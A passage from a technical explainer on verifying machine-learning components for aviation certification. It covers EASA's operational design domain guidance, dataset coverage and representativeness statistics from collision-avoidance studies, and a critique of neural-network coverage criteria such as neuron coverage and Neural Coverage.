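EASA has the applicant derive the component's operational design domain (ODD) from the operational domain of the whole system. If a camera-based detector performs poorly in visibility below five kilometres, the applicant can exclude those conditions from the component's ODD and rely on other equipment to cover them. Occasionally the component's ODD is wider than the system's domain, because data from outside the system's limits can improve the model's performance.

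Some conditions, such as weather or season, have no obvious numerical scale. Developers can sometimes find one, for instance by replacing times of day with ranges of illuminance. EASA wants experts on both the system and the component to review the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies. This review is important because comparing a dataset with the list of parameters cannot reveal that one is missing from the list.

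### Dividing the ODD into cells

To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing each parameter's range into intervals, or bins. The ODD then becomes a grid of cells, each combining one bin from every parameter, and developers count the data points in each cell. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues tried this at the German Aerospace Center on VCAS, the simplified collision-avoidance system for climbs and descents, in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026).

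| VCAS parameter | Range | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the intruder | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 |
| Previous advisory | 9 possible values | 9 |

Multiplying the bins gives 55,296,000 cells. The team first left out the previous advisory, which does not describe the geometry of the encounter, and the intruder's vertical rate, because the intruder flew level in all their simulations. That left 192,000 cells. They then removed cells from which a collision could not follow. With τ seconds to go and a maximum vertical rate of 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second, an aircraft can come within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude only if the present difference is at most:

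h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 · τ) feet

Ten seconds before closest approach, for example, the limit is 633 feet. At about 26 seconds or more before closest approach, it exceeds 1,500 feet and excludes nothing. The team also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. The altitude limit removes about a fifth of the cells, and the second rule removes half of the rest, leaving 76,416.

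The team's 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations reached only 2,001 of the remaining cells, or 2.6%. Low coverage was to be expected because the simulations had served other purposes, and the list of 74,415 empty cells shows developers which scenarios to add. Still, a very large dataset can evidently cover little of an ODD, since successive rows from one encounter tend to fall into the same cell or a neighbouring one.

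Stefani and colleagues describe the removal of impossible and harmless cells as conservative. The much larger reduction, from 55 million cells to 192,000, came from leaving out two parameters. VCAS still uses one of them, the previous advisory, so every cell could be filled even if VCAS responds badly to one of the advisory's nine values. Removing diverging encounters also assumes the network will not send the aircraft back towards the intruder, which is an error a test should look for.

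A cell counts as covered once it contains a single data point, so the team calls coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. One correct answer in a cell is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95% there, according to the formula for tests without failures. Showing a rate below 1% in every cell would take about 300 random points in each, or 23 million in total. Coverage also depends on bin width. Wide bins can hide gaps, and an applicant could reach 100% by making them wide enough. The team made its altitude bins 30 feet wide, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320.

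### Pairwise coverage

Every added parameter multiplies the number of cells. An ODD with 20 parameters of 10 bins each has 10^20 cells, and a computer checking a billion per second would take about 3,000 years to check them all. Under objective LM-16, the applicant must confirm that verification of the trained model is complete. EASA lists evaluating performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters" as one anticipated means of doing so.

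In software testing, pairwise coverage means that every combination of two bins from two different parameters occurs in at least one test. Twenty parameters with ten bins each form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. Each pair has 10 × 10 = 100 combinations of bins, so there are 19,000 combinations to cover. Each test covers one combination from every pair, so at least 100 tests are necessary, and standard algorithms achieve pairwise coverage with about 200.

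The saving has a price when a failure needs three conditions at once. Suppose the aircraft detector misses a white aircraft in haze against a low sun, because only then does the aircraft have almost no contrast with the sky. Four tests cover every pair of conditions:

| Test | Sun | Air | Aircraft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Clear | Dark | Detected |
| 2 | High | Hazy | White | Detected |
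| 3 | Low | Clear | White | Detected |
| 4 | Low | Hazy | Dark | Detected |

The dataset includes low sun with haze, low sun with a white aircraft, and haze with a white aircraft. Pairwise coverage is 100% and the detector has passed every test, but it fails when all three conditions occur together, and no test has included that combination.

With ten bins per parameter, any three parameters have 1,000 combinations, and 200 tests can cover at most 200 of them. Covering every combination of three parameters takes at least 1,000 tests, and covering every combination of four takes at least 10,000. Running that many tests is feasible in a simulator but expensive with real flights. A random test set of 15,000 images may also miss some combinations. If 1% of images have a low sun, 2% have haze and 20% show a white aircraft, independently of each other, then on average one image in 25,000 has all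 three.

The MLEAP Consortium tried a method that searches for missing combinations of any size. It counts the examples that match a pattern such as "low sun, any air, white aircraft" and reports the broadest patterns with fewer examples than a chosen threshold. Narrower versions of a rare pattern are at least as rare, so the search can skip them. The method recovered well-known imbalances in the Titanic passenger list, a small teaching dataset, including the small share of men among the survivors. The consortium expected the method to be slow and possibly unworkable for datasets with many features. Twenty parameters with ten bins each, plus the option "any", allow 11^20 patterns.

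### Goodness-of-fit tests

A dataset can fill every cell and still have the wrong proportions. To check them, developers need a target distribution for each parameter, which states how often each value should occur. A goodness-of-fit test then shows whether the dataset differs from the target by more than chance would explain. For simple parameters such as altitude, EASA mentions several of these tests, including the chi-squared test. If bin i should contain a share pᵢ of n examples and actually contains Oᵢ examples, the test uses:

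χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − n·pᵢ)² / (n·pᵢ)

If 10% of flights take place in haze and 110 of 1,000 images are hazy, χ² is 10²/100 + 10²/900, or about 1.1. The dataset passes because this is below 3.84, which χ² for two bins exceeds by chance only 5% of the time. If 11,000 of 100,000 images are hazy, the share is still 11%, but χ² is 111 and the dataset fails. A dataset with 15 hazy images out of 100 passes, although that is 50% more than expected. The test is therefore easier for applicants to pass if they collect little data. Even with modest amounts, it can reject data that look like a good match, as happened in the ForMuLA project of EASA and Collins Aerospace.

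### The collision-avoidance study of August 2026

The German Aerospace Center team encountered this problem when it moved from checking completeness to checking representativeness. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) again uses 1.97 million rows of simulation data, this time for both HCAS and VCAS. The simulated encounters began about 55 seconds before closest approach, and the aircraft automatically followed the system's advice from about 30 seconds before it.

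The team first set the target distributions. They recommend deriving these from real operations where possible, then representative simulations, then physical assumptions, and finally expert knowledge or existing standards. For this demonstration, they relied on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions. They assumed that the aircraft's own vertical rate was normally distributed, because aircraft rarely climb or descend at extreme rates. They assumed that the time to closest approach was uniformly distributed, because it falls steadily while the simulator records at fixed intervals.

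They then tried the chi-squared test on the time to closest approach in VCAS, which should have passed because they knew it was almost uniform. The p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a mismatch at least as large, stayed many orders of magnitude below the usual limit of 0.05, however many bins they used. With so many rows, even a negligible deviation was statistically significant. The test also assumes that rows are independent, and successive moments of one encounter are not. The team therefore stopped using the test to decide whether data were representative and instead used two measures of the deviation's size.

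The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the target share P(x) of each bin with the observed share Q(x):

D = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

This measure is zero if the distributions match and grows quickly when the dataset has little data where the target requires it. An empty bin would make it infinite, so the team gave empty bins a share of one in a million. The team states Cramér's V as √(χ²/n). Dividing by n removes the effect of the dataset's size, so in the haze example V is 0.033 for both the 1,000 and the 100,000 images.

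EASA prescribes no limits for either measure. The team proposed its own as engineering guidance and based those for V on the statistician Jacob Cohen's conventions for the behavioural sciences.

| Rating | Kullback-Leibler divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
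| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

To count as representative, a parameter must have data in every bin and then reach an acceptable rating, such as "good", on both measures. Four of the eight parameters did so.

| Parameter | Target | Bins with data | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS: relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.038 (fail) | 0.168 (good) |
| VCAS: own vertical rate | Normal | 64.35% | 1.551 (fail) | 0.236 (moderate) |
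| VCAS: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| HCAS: distance to intruder | Uniform | 100% | 0.024 (excellent) | 0.021 (excellent) |
| HCAS: bearing | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.116 (fail) | 0.278 (moderate) |
| HCAS: relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.160 (fail) | 0.556 (fail) |
| HCAS: intruder's speed | Uniform | 100% | 0.044 (excellent) | 0.020 (excellent) |
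| HCAS: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.002 (excellent) | 0.006 (excellent) |

Counting filled bins is not enough to establish coverage. For relative altitude, the data reached almost 90% of the bins, but most data points lay within 500 feet of the intruder's altitude, while the target distribution spread over 2,800 feet in each direction. The target distribution may be unrealistic, because Stefani and colleagues note that realistic encounters also cluster at small altitude differences. They recommend replacing the assumed distributions with ones from surveillance data. The excellent result for the time to closest approach is not very informative either, since it follows from recording at fixed intervals.

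The ratings for V are probably milder because of how the team calculated it. With at most 1.97 million rows, the V of 0.0013 for time to closest approach implies a χ² of at most 3.3. Chance alone produces a χ² of about 99 for 100 bins, so this parameter should have passed the chi-squared test easily, but it failed by a wide margin. The numbers fit if the team also divided χ² by the number of bins minus one, and their discussion mentions dividing by the degrees of freedom. Cohen's limits apply to V without this extra division. Removing it makes V about ten times larger for parameters with 100 bins. Relative altitude then has a V of about 1.7 and bearing about 2.8, which are clear failures, and distance to the intruder drops from excellent to moderate.

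The team instead explains the disagreement by saying that empty bins inflate the divergence. This cannot explain the disagreement for bearing, where fewer than 1% of the bins were empty and contributed less than 0.1 to a divergence of 1.12.

All these comparisons treat one parameter at a time. A camera dataset may meet its targets of 10% of images with haze and 10% with a low sun, yet contain no image with both. The completeness check covers such combinations. The team checks proportions first because correcting them means adding data, which also changes the combinations in the dataset.

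Filling empty cells can upset the proportions. The MLEAP Consortium describes a similar conflict between representativeness and balance, where balance is an even spread of examples over all values. A balanced dataset contains many edge cases, which is useful for safety, but it no longer reflects how often they occur. The consortium found no standard method for resolving this conflict and recommends expert analysis. In a test set, developers can at least weight the rare cases, as with the low-sun images.

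### Describing what an image contains

EASA warns that simple parameters may be too shallow for images. Two photographs can have the same time of day, brightness and contrast, although one shows an aircraft above a ploughed field and the other an aircraft above a harbour full of white boats. A table of these parameters would show no difference between the images, but a detector may find only one of the aircraft. Developers have tried several ways of comparing the content of images directly.

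Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the data vary most. Projecting the data onto two of them gives a plot in which empty areas may point to missing examples. The MLEAP Consortium tried this on ACAS Xu data, which have only eight features. It believed the data were complete and expected an even cloud of points, but the points formed vertical lines with clear gaps between them, probably because each feature took only 5 to 41 distinct values. Practically all the variation also lay along a single direction, so the second axis added almost nothing. The consortium called the result inconclusive. Gaps would be even harder to interpret in a plot of images, which are more complex than this numerical data.

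Entropy measures how varied the pixel values in an image are. The consortium used it to compare photographs of crops and weeds taken by two robotics teams with different cameras. The entropy distributions were similar, so the consortium concluded that one team's images could be considered representative of the other's. This conclusion seems too strong, because shuffling all the pixels of an image would leave its entropy unchanged.

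Learned embeddings reflect an input's content more closely. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network computes for an input, ideally so that similar inputs get similar lists. The consortium compared two sets of three spoken commands with matching meanings, such as "Fetch my shoes" and "Go get me my shoes". The average similarity between the sets was 86% with one network's embeddings, 66% with another's and 52% with a third's. Repeated runs of the first network on the same recordings gave averages between 76% and 91%. Because the score varies this much between networks and runs, an applicant could hardly base a claim on it.

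Cleanlab, a tool for finding problems in datasets, uses the representation inside the developers' own model. With a model that was 97% accurate, it flagged 2,602 outliers, 722 near-duplicates and 120 labelling errors in 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Some of the outliers were barely legible and deserved attention. When the consortium switched to a model that was 75% accurate, most of the flagged outliers were digits that a person could read easily, so they reflected weaknesses in the model more than in the data. Cleanlab also examines only images already in the dataset, so it cannot directly show that an operating condition is missing.

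EASA describes a further option, a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a dataset comes from the intended distribution. Developers verify it by checking that it gives high values for data from that distribution and low values for other data. Neither kind of data needs labels, so the check takes little effort. But developers can test the discriminator only on unsuitable data that they have thought to collect. A discriminator that gives low values for night-time and infrared images may still give high values for images containing wildfire smoke.

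The consortium reviewed more than 80 references, identified over fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and tested the most promising methods. None isolated even some of these factors, and all required rigorous expert analysis. The consortium still considers the methods useful for structuring an assessment, and recommends combining requirements from the ODD with feedback from the trained model. EASA has adopted much of this position and expects applicants to assess completeness case by case, using several methods and, in most cases, extensive expert judgement. Two competent experts may therefore reach different conclusions about the same image dataset, and there is no accepted metric for deciding between them.

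### Driving datasets

Car makers face the same problem with camera images and have developed routines for it. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes these routines from the perspective of Qualcomm, a chip manufacturer. Developers first write requirements for the dataset. Some concern the labels, such as a minimum number of different traffic lights and signs, or a note of whether an object is partly hidden. Others concern the driving conditions, such as the distance driven in each country, the weather, the light, and the share of city and motorway driving.

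Verifying the dataset largely means comparing its contents with these requirements and checking the labels. Software now proposes many of the labels, while people review difficult scenes, such as bad weather or several road users hiding one another. Where examples are missing, developers plan further drives that fill as many gaps as possible over the shortest distance. Abbaspour and colleagues speak of covering the conditions jointly, which matters because a dataset can meet the minimums for rain and for night without containing a rainy night. For dangerous scenes, developers can add simulated data. The Adver-City dataset, for example, recreates road layouts from accident reports and adds glare and heavy fog. Developers also divide the test data by operating conditions so that they can identify poor results in specific conditions, such as at night or on motorways.

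Developers need data from the road to validate the requirements themselves. In a process called a data flywheel, they identify scenes in which a deployed model probably made a mistake, correct the labels, retrain the model and redeploy it. Waymo uses a separate model to flag poor driving in a record of more than 100 million autonomous miles. Tesla has collected data from over nine billion miles of supervised driving. Data on this scale can reveal conditions missing from the requirements.

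A data flywheel works only if a person or a piece of software detects the mistake. If the model and the flagging software both miss a pedestrian at the edge of the road, and no incident follows, the scene will probably never reach the developers. The scenes that reach them are harder than ordinary driving, so the error rate on these scenes is a poor estimate of the average error rate.

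## Coverage measured inside the network

Testers of conventional software record which parts of the program their tests have run. Since 2017, researchers have proposed similar coverage criteria for neural networks, with neurons in place of lines of code. Unlike comparing a dataset with the ODD, applying these criteria requires looking inside the model.

### Code coverage and MC/DC

Statement coverage, the simplest criterion for conventional software, requires tests to run every statement at least once. The most critical aviation software has to meet a stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Where a program chooses between two actions, the choice is called the decision, and the yes-or-no questions behind it are called the conditions. For MC/DC, tests must show that each condition can change the decision while the others stay the same.

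Suppose a drone should climb if an intruder is closer than 500 metres or less than 20 seconds away, provided the drone is below its maximum altitude. Four tests achieve MC/DC, following a pattern from Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*:

| Test | Closer than 500 m | Less than 20 s away | Below maximum altitude | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Stay level |
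| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Climb |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | Stay level |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Climb |

Tests 1 and 2 already give every condition and the decision both values. However, a faulty program that ignored the intruder and climbed whenever it was below its maximum altitude would pass both and fail only when test 3 was run. Tests 2 and 3 differ only in distance, tests 3 and 4 only in time, and tests 1 and 4 only in altitude. MC/DC needs at least one more test than there are conditions, so 10 conditions take 11 tests or slightly more, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

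Testers write their tests from the requirements and measure coverage afterwards. If the tests never run some piece of code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code serves no purpose. An engineer can read the specific lines that the tests missed, though full coverage does not prove that a program is correct.

### Network criteria computed on six neurons

A small network from Sun and colleagues is enough to compute the main criteria by hand. It takes two numbers, x and y, and has two layers of three neurons:

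A = 4x + y, B = −2y, C = y − x

P = 2A − 7B + C, Q = 3A + 6B − 5C, R = −A + 4B + 9C

Every neuron outputs zero if its sum is negative, a rule known as ReLU. Suppose the training inputs fill the square in which x and y lie between −4 and 4. The highest output of each neuron in training is then as shown in the last row:

| Input (x, y) | A | B | C | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 32 |
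| (0, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| (4, −1) | 15 | 2 | 0 | 16 | 57 | 0 |
| (8, 0) | 32 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 96 | 0 |
| Training maximum | 20 | 8 | 8 | 40 | 84 | 72 |

DeepXplore, a testing tool from 2017, introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. With a threshold of zero, (0, 4) activates A, C, P and R, and (0, −1) activates B, Q and R, so these two tests together reach 100% coverage.

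DeepGauge (2018) defines finer coverage criteria. For one of them, k-multisection coverage, testers divide the range of values each neuron takes on the training data into k equal sections, then calculate the share of sections that the tests reach. With k = 3, the six neurons have 18 sections. The two tests above reach 8 of them (44%), and adding (4, −1) raises this to 11 (61%).

Other DeepGauge criteria count neurons whose outputs go beyond their training range. The input (8, 0) pushes A, P and Q above their training maxima, so strong neuron activation coverage is 3 out of 6. Neuron boundary coverage also includes the lower limits. No neuron here can output less than zero, so six of the 12 limits cannot be crossed and this coverage can never exceed 50%. Inputs unlike the training data can raise both measures, but some of those inputs may lie outside the ODD.

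Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC by treating a neuron as a decision and the neurons of the previous layer as its conditions. Sign-sign coverage of a pair requires two tests between which the condition neuron and the decision neuron both switch on or off, while the other condition neurons do not switch. Between (0, −1) and (4, −1), A switches on while B and C do not switch. P switches on and R switches off, which covers A–P and A–R, two of the nine pairs between the layers. Q stays on but rises from 12 to 57, which covers A–Q under sign-value coverage, where a large enough change in the decision neuron's value replaces the switch. Two further criteria, value-sign and value-value coverage, apply when no condition neuron switches.

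Surprise adequacy measures how much the neuron outputs for a test input differ from those for the training inputs. One version divides the distance from the test input to the nearest training input of the same class by the distance from that training input to the nearest training input of another class. For example, if the training set consists of (0, −1) from one class and (0, 4) from another, and the network assigns (4, −1) to the class of (0, −1), the distances in the first layer are 15 and 6, and the surprise is 2.5. Surprise coverage divides a range of surprise values into buckets and counts those that contain at least one test input. Comparing every test input with every training input is slow. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) reports that it took more than 12 hours for one test set on ImageNet.

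Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which does without thresholds and sections. For each layer of m neurons, it uses the variance of every neuron's output and the covariance of every pair, which shows how far the two vary together:

NLC = Σ over layers of (1/m²) · Σ |cov(i, j)|

The inner sum runs over all i and j in the layer, and cov(i, i) is the variance. For the tests (0, 4) and (0, −1), the first layer contributes 25/9, or about 2.8, and the second contributes 576/9, or 64. NLC is therefore about 66.8, but it has no maximum value to compare this with.

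### Full coverage from a handful of inputs

Real networks can also reach full neuron coverage with few inputs. Sekhon (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, cites Sun and colleagues' finding that 25 random inputs come close to 100%. In Sekhon's own experiments with LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits, two inputs reached 100%, yet further tests still exposed many faults. Coverage does not always rise this fast, and ten random inputs gave an average of only 30.5% across three LeNet networks.

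Stricter criteria are harder to satisfy, but the number of things to cover grows quickly. Sekhon's alternative requires pairwise coverage of the on-off states of neuron triples, each made up of two neurons in one layer and one in the next. Ten random inputs covered 8.9% on average, and 550 inputs generated for the purpose covered 31%. LeNet-5, still a small network, has 651,720 such triples. For sign-sign coverage, there are almost 17 million neuron pairs between two neighbouring layers of 4,096 neurons each.

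Sun and colleagues achieved high sign-sign coverage on ten small networks that they trained to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, with at least 97% accuracy. A ReLU network is a linear function once the on-off state of every neuron is fixed, so a standard solver can search for the smallest change to an image that meets a test condition. Each solver call took less than a second. Coverage reached 86.7% to 100%, and 5.8% to 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial examples, meaning that a small change to the image changed the network's answer. This does not establish that the criterion finds faults, because the solver's search for the smallest possible change may account for many of the adversarial examples.

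### Coverage and robustness

If coverage measures how well developers have tested and improved a network, networks with higher coverage might be more robust. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on 100 models. They trained 25 networks from four families on MNIST or CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then attacked each network with three methods and retrained it separately on each method's successful attacks, producing another 75 models. The experiment took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

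The comparison used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two measures rank the models in the same order and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders. τ ranged from −0.16 to −0.29 between neuron coverage and CLEVER, an estimate of the smallest input change that can alter a network's answer. At −0.29, the two measures rank roughly 65% of model pairs in opposite orders. Strong neuron activation coverage was the only coverage criterion that correlated positively with robustness, and the correlation was weak and appeared only on CIFAR-10.

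The gain in coverage from adding attack images to the tests also did not predict the gain in robustness from retraining on them. Dong and colleagues suggest that this is possibly because retraining adjusts the whole network and may produce a rather different model, whereas a failed test in conventional software leads to a repair of the faulty code.

Dong and colleagues used the same standard test sets to measure coverage of the original and retrained models. Their correlations therefore show that high coverage does not indicate a robust model, but they do not establish whether a test set with higher coverage finds more faults in a given model.

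In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues found that neuron coverage had no positive or strong correlation with finding defects, with how natural the test inputs looked, or with how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes, according to the summary by Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) in *NPC*. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, report that the study also found that raising coverage can produce less natural inputs and may even be associated with finding fewer faults. Xie and colleagues cite another experiment in which coverage criteria failed to distinguish equally large sets of natural images with different error rates.

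### Test diversity as an alternative

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, compared coverage with measures of how varied the test images are. Their preferred measure, geometric diversity, describes every image by a list of features from VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet. If the rows of a matrix V are the feature lists of the images in a set S, then:

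G(S) = det(V · Vᵀ)

This is the squared volume of the shape that the lists span. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1. If the second image has features (0.8, 0.6) instead, it is more similar to the first and the diversity falls to 0.36. Two identical images give zero, so testers have to remove duplicates first. The set must also contain fewer images than there are features. Testers need neither labels nor access to the model under test, which is an advantage over coverage.

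Counting faults is difficult because a network may get 50 similar images wrong for the same reason. Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped wrongly classified images by their features and by the correct and predicted classes, and counted each group as one fault. They found between 85 and 187 faults in each of six combinations of model and dataset. To check the method, they retrained two CIFAR-10 models on 85% of the images from one group at a time. The retrained models got 67% and 69% of the group's remaining images right on average, compared with 28% and 30% of images from other groups. The groups therefore seem to capture different faults, though not perfectly.

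The team then drew 60 random test sets of each size, from 100 to 1,000 images, and compared their scores with the number of faults they found. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1. The following results are for CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images:

| Model and dataset | Geometric diversity | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 to 0.32 | −0.22 to 0.22 |
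| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.26 to 0.37 | −0.07 to 0.29 |
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 0.28 to 0.39 | −0.06 to 0.24 |
| LeNet-4, Fashion-MNIST | 0.26 to 0.32 | −0.06 to 0.25 |

Neuron coverage had a statistically significant correlation in only two of these 20 comparisons. Other coverage criteria were just as inconsistent. For LeNet-1, strong neuron activation coverage had a correlation with faults of −0.28 for sets of 100 images and 0.27 for sets of 200.

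Geometric diversity is clearly the more consistent measure, but even its highest correlation, 0.39, accounts for only about 15% of the variation in ranks. The result may also be biased, because VGG-16 features determine both the diversity score and the grouping into faults, so a varied set might cover more groups for that reason alone. The team checked this by grouping all test images, including those the model got right. Sets that covered more of these groups did not contain more faults, which makes the bias less likely. The networks were also rather inaccurate (LeNet-5 reached only 87.9% on MNIST), so the results may not carry over to a detector whose errors are rare.

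### The dispute over Neural Coverage

Yuan and colleagues had a different explanation for the disappointing results. They argued that older criteria treat neurons as separate units although the neurons of a layer work together, and that thresholds discard most of the information in their outputs. To compare criteria, they built test sets whose order they considered obvious: a good criterion should give the original test images a higher score than noisy copies of 100 of them. For ResNet50, a common image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, the gain in coverage over the training data was:

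| Test set | k-multisection coverage, k = 100 | NLC |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 original images | 8.5% | 1.03 |
| 100,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 28.4% | 0.47 |
| 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 27.0% | 0.05 |

NLC ranked the sets in the expected order for three image classifiers on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for a network that classifies film reviews. The older criteria mostly scored the largest set highest. NLC was also higher for adversarial examples. On the same ResNet50, it rose from 1.0 for the test images to 22.9 for images from a strong attack, while neuron coverage fell from 2.15% to 1.43%.

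Kim and colleagues (ICSE 2026) argue that NLC is not a coverage criterion. In their view, coverage should never fall when testers add tests, because new tests cannot undo what earlier ones exercised. It should also not depend on the order of the tests, and it should have a known maximum so that testers can tell when to stop.

NLC can fall when tests are added. Suppose a neuron outputs +10 and −10 on two tests. The mean is zero and the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5, even though the new tests may include interesting borderline cases.

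Yuan and colleagues had noticed that adding a test could lower the coverage value, and they ignored any test that did. The final value for the same four tests then depends on their order. If the tests with outputs +10 and −10 come first, those with outputs +5 and −5 are ignored and the final value is 100. If +5 and −5 come first, the value starts at 25 and rises to 62.5 when the larger outputs are added.

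To measure the effect of image order, Kim and colleagues shuffled complete test sets 20 times. On CIFAR-10, the lowest NLC value was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network. On ImageNet, the difference was 7.46% to 10.42%. An applicant could therefore raise the reported coverage by several per cent by rearranging the images.

They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, so NLC reflects very little of the other layers' behaviour. The six-neuron network has the same problem, with 96% of its NLC coming from P, Q and R because their outputs are larger. Reporting NLC separately for each layer would solve this.

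Adding up the covariances also loses information. Kim and colleagues give two covariance matrices for three neurons, each with variances of 4. In one, the first and second neurons have a covariance of 1, as do the second and third. In the other, only the first and third vary together, with a covariance of 2. NLC is the same for both. They suggest using the determinant instead, which is 56 for the first matrix and 48 for the second, but acknowledge that this would not make the measure a proper coverage criterion. The determinant is also zero unless there are more tests than neurons in the layer.

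Finally, Kim and colleagues question how Yuan and colleagues ranked the test sets. A set of adversarial examples may reveal many faults while leaving most ordinary situations untested, so there is no reason to expect higher coverage from it. As a counterexample to the ranking, Kim and colleagues made 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 model and counted how many each test set detected. The original images detected 44. Images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the model's answers detected 46, although Yuan and colleagues had assumed that such images were the weaker tests. The evidence is thin because the difference is only two and because Yuan and colleagues had based their assumption partly on size, comparing 1,000 altered images with 10,000 originals, whereas Kim and colleagues seem to have altered the whole test set.

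The objections to NLC as a measure of completeness are much stronger, but they do not show that the older criteria are adequate. Neuron coverage never falls as tests are added, does not depend on their order and has a maximum of 100%, but a couple of images may be enough to reach that maximum.

### Generating tests and choosing images to label

Testers may be able to use a measure to choose what to try next even if they cannot use it to decide when to stop. Yuan and colleagues started with 1,000 images and altered them repeatedly, for example by rotating or blurring them, keeping an altered image only if it raised the chosen measure. With ResNet50 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using NLC led to more errors than random changes or any of the older criteria they tried. Kim and colleagues agree that this experiment was properly designed and that NLC can guide test generation. The lack of a maximum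 matters little for this purpose, since each error found is useful whatever the final score.

A manufacturer may have a million unlabelled frames from test flights and enough money to label only 10,000. Geometric diversity can help it avoid paying to label thousands of nearly identical frames, and surprise adequacy can help it find frames that the network processes unusually. The manufacturer still needs a separate random test set to estimate the error rate in operation.

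Most language models are transformers, in which the same neurons process every token (a word or part of a word). A single long text can therefore exercise a neuron thousands of times, and testers have to decide whether to count outputs per token or per text. Many transformers also use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so they lack the clear point at which a neuron switches on that sign-based criteria rely on. Yuan and colleagues met a related difficulty with their film-review network, an older type that reads a text step by step. They treated every step as a separate layer, which gave 129 layers.

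### Neurons and requirements

Suppose the six-neuron network advises a left turn if P is greater than R, and a right turn otherwise. The inputs (0, 4) and (0, −1) reach full neuron coverage, but the network advises a right turn both times. A tester could therefore report 100% coverage without seeing the network advise a left turn.

Code coverage is informative partly because inputs that take the same path through a program tend to succeed or fail together. Aghababaeyan and colleagues point out that adversarial examples violate this assumption for neural networks. Two images may look the same to a person and activate largely the same neurons, yet the network may classify only one of them correctly. A correct result on one input is therefore only weak evidence that the network will correctly classify other inputs that activate the same neurons.

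Coverage can also change when behaviour does not. Doubling all the weights leading into A, B and C and halving those leading out leaves the outputs of P, Q and R unchanged, but raises the first layer's contribution to NLC from 2.8 to 11.1. Adding a neuron that never activates has no effect on the advice, but makes 100% neuron coverage impossible.

If no test activates a neuron, an engineer cannot tell from its weights whether a test is missing or the neuron is unnecessary, whereas they could read an unexecuted line of code to find out. Full coverage also cannot reveal behaviour that the network never learned. If the training data contained no white aircraft in haze, the network may have no neuron that responds to them, so the tester would see no gap in coverage.

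Xie and colleagues tried to connect coverage more closely to the network's decisions. Their method works backwards from an answer and divides responsibility for it among the neurons of each layer. The neurons with the largest shares form a critical path. Blocking the outputs along these paths changed 98.9% of the answers on average. The team groups the paths of the training images and measures how far the tests exercise new ones. The resulting criteria responded better than neuron coverage to natural errors and to how evenly the answers were spread over the classes. However, a path only shows which neurons produced an answer, so a tester still has to look at the image to find out whether the answer was right and which requirement it concerned.

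## Testing with perturbed and unusual inputs

Testers can examine stability and robustness more directly by perturbing an input and comparing the outputs. For example, they take an image in which the detector finds the aircraft, add noise or fog, and run the detector again.

### Choosing disturbances and setting a pass mark

Testers first need a list of disturbances, and the ISO/IEC draft describes two ways to compile one. They can break the intended domain down into conditions such as weather and light and work out how each could alter the input, or they can start from failures in the field. For a camera, the list might contain sensor noise, blur from vibration, fog, dirt on the lens, dead pixels and compression errors. Testers can check the list for gaps against the MLEAP Consortium's distinction between disturbances of pixels, objects, scenes and whole scenarios. Almost everything on the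 camera list affects pixels.

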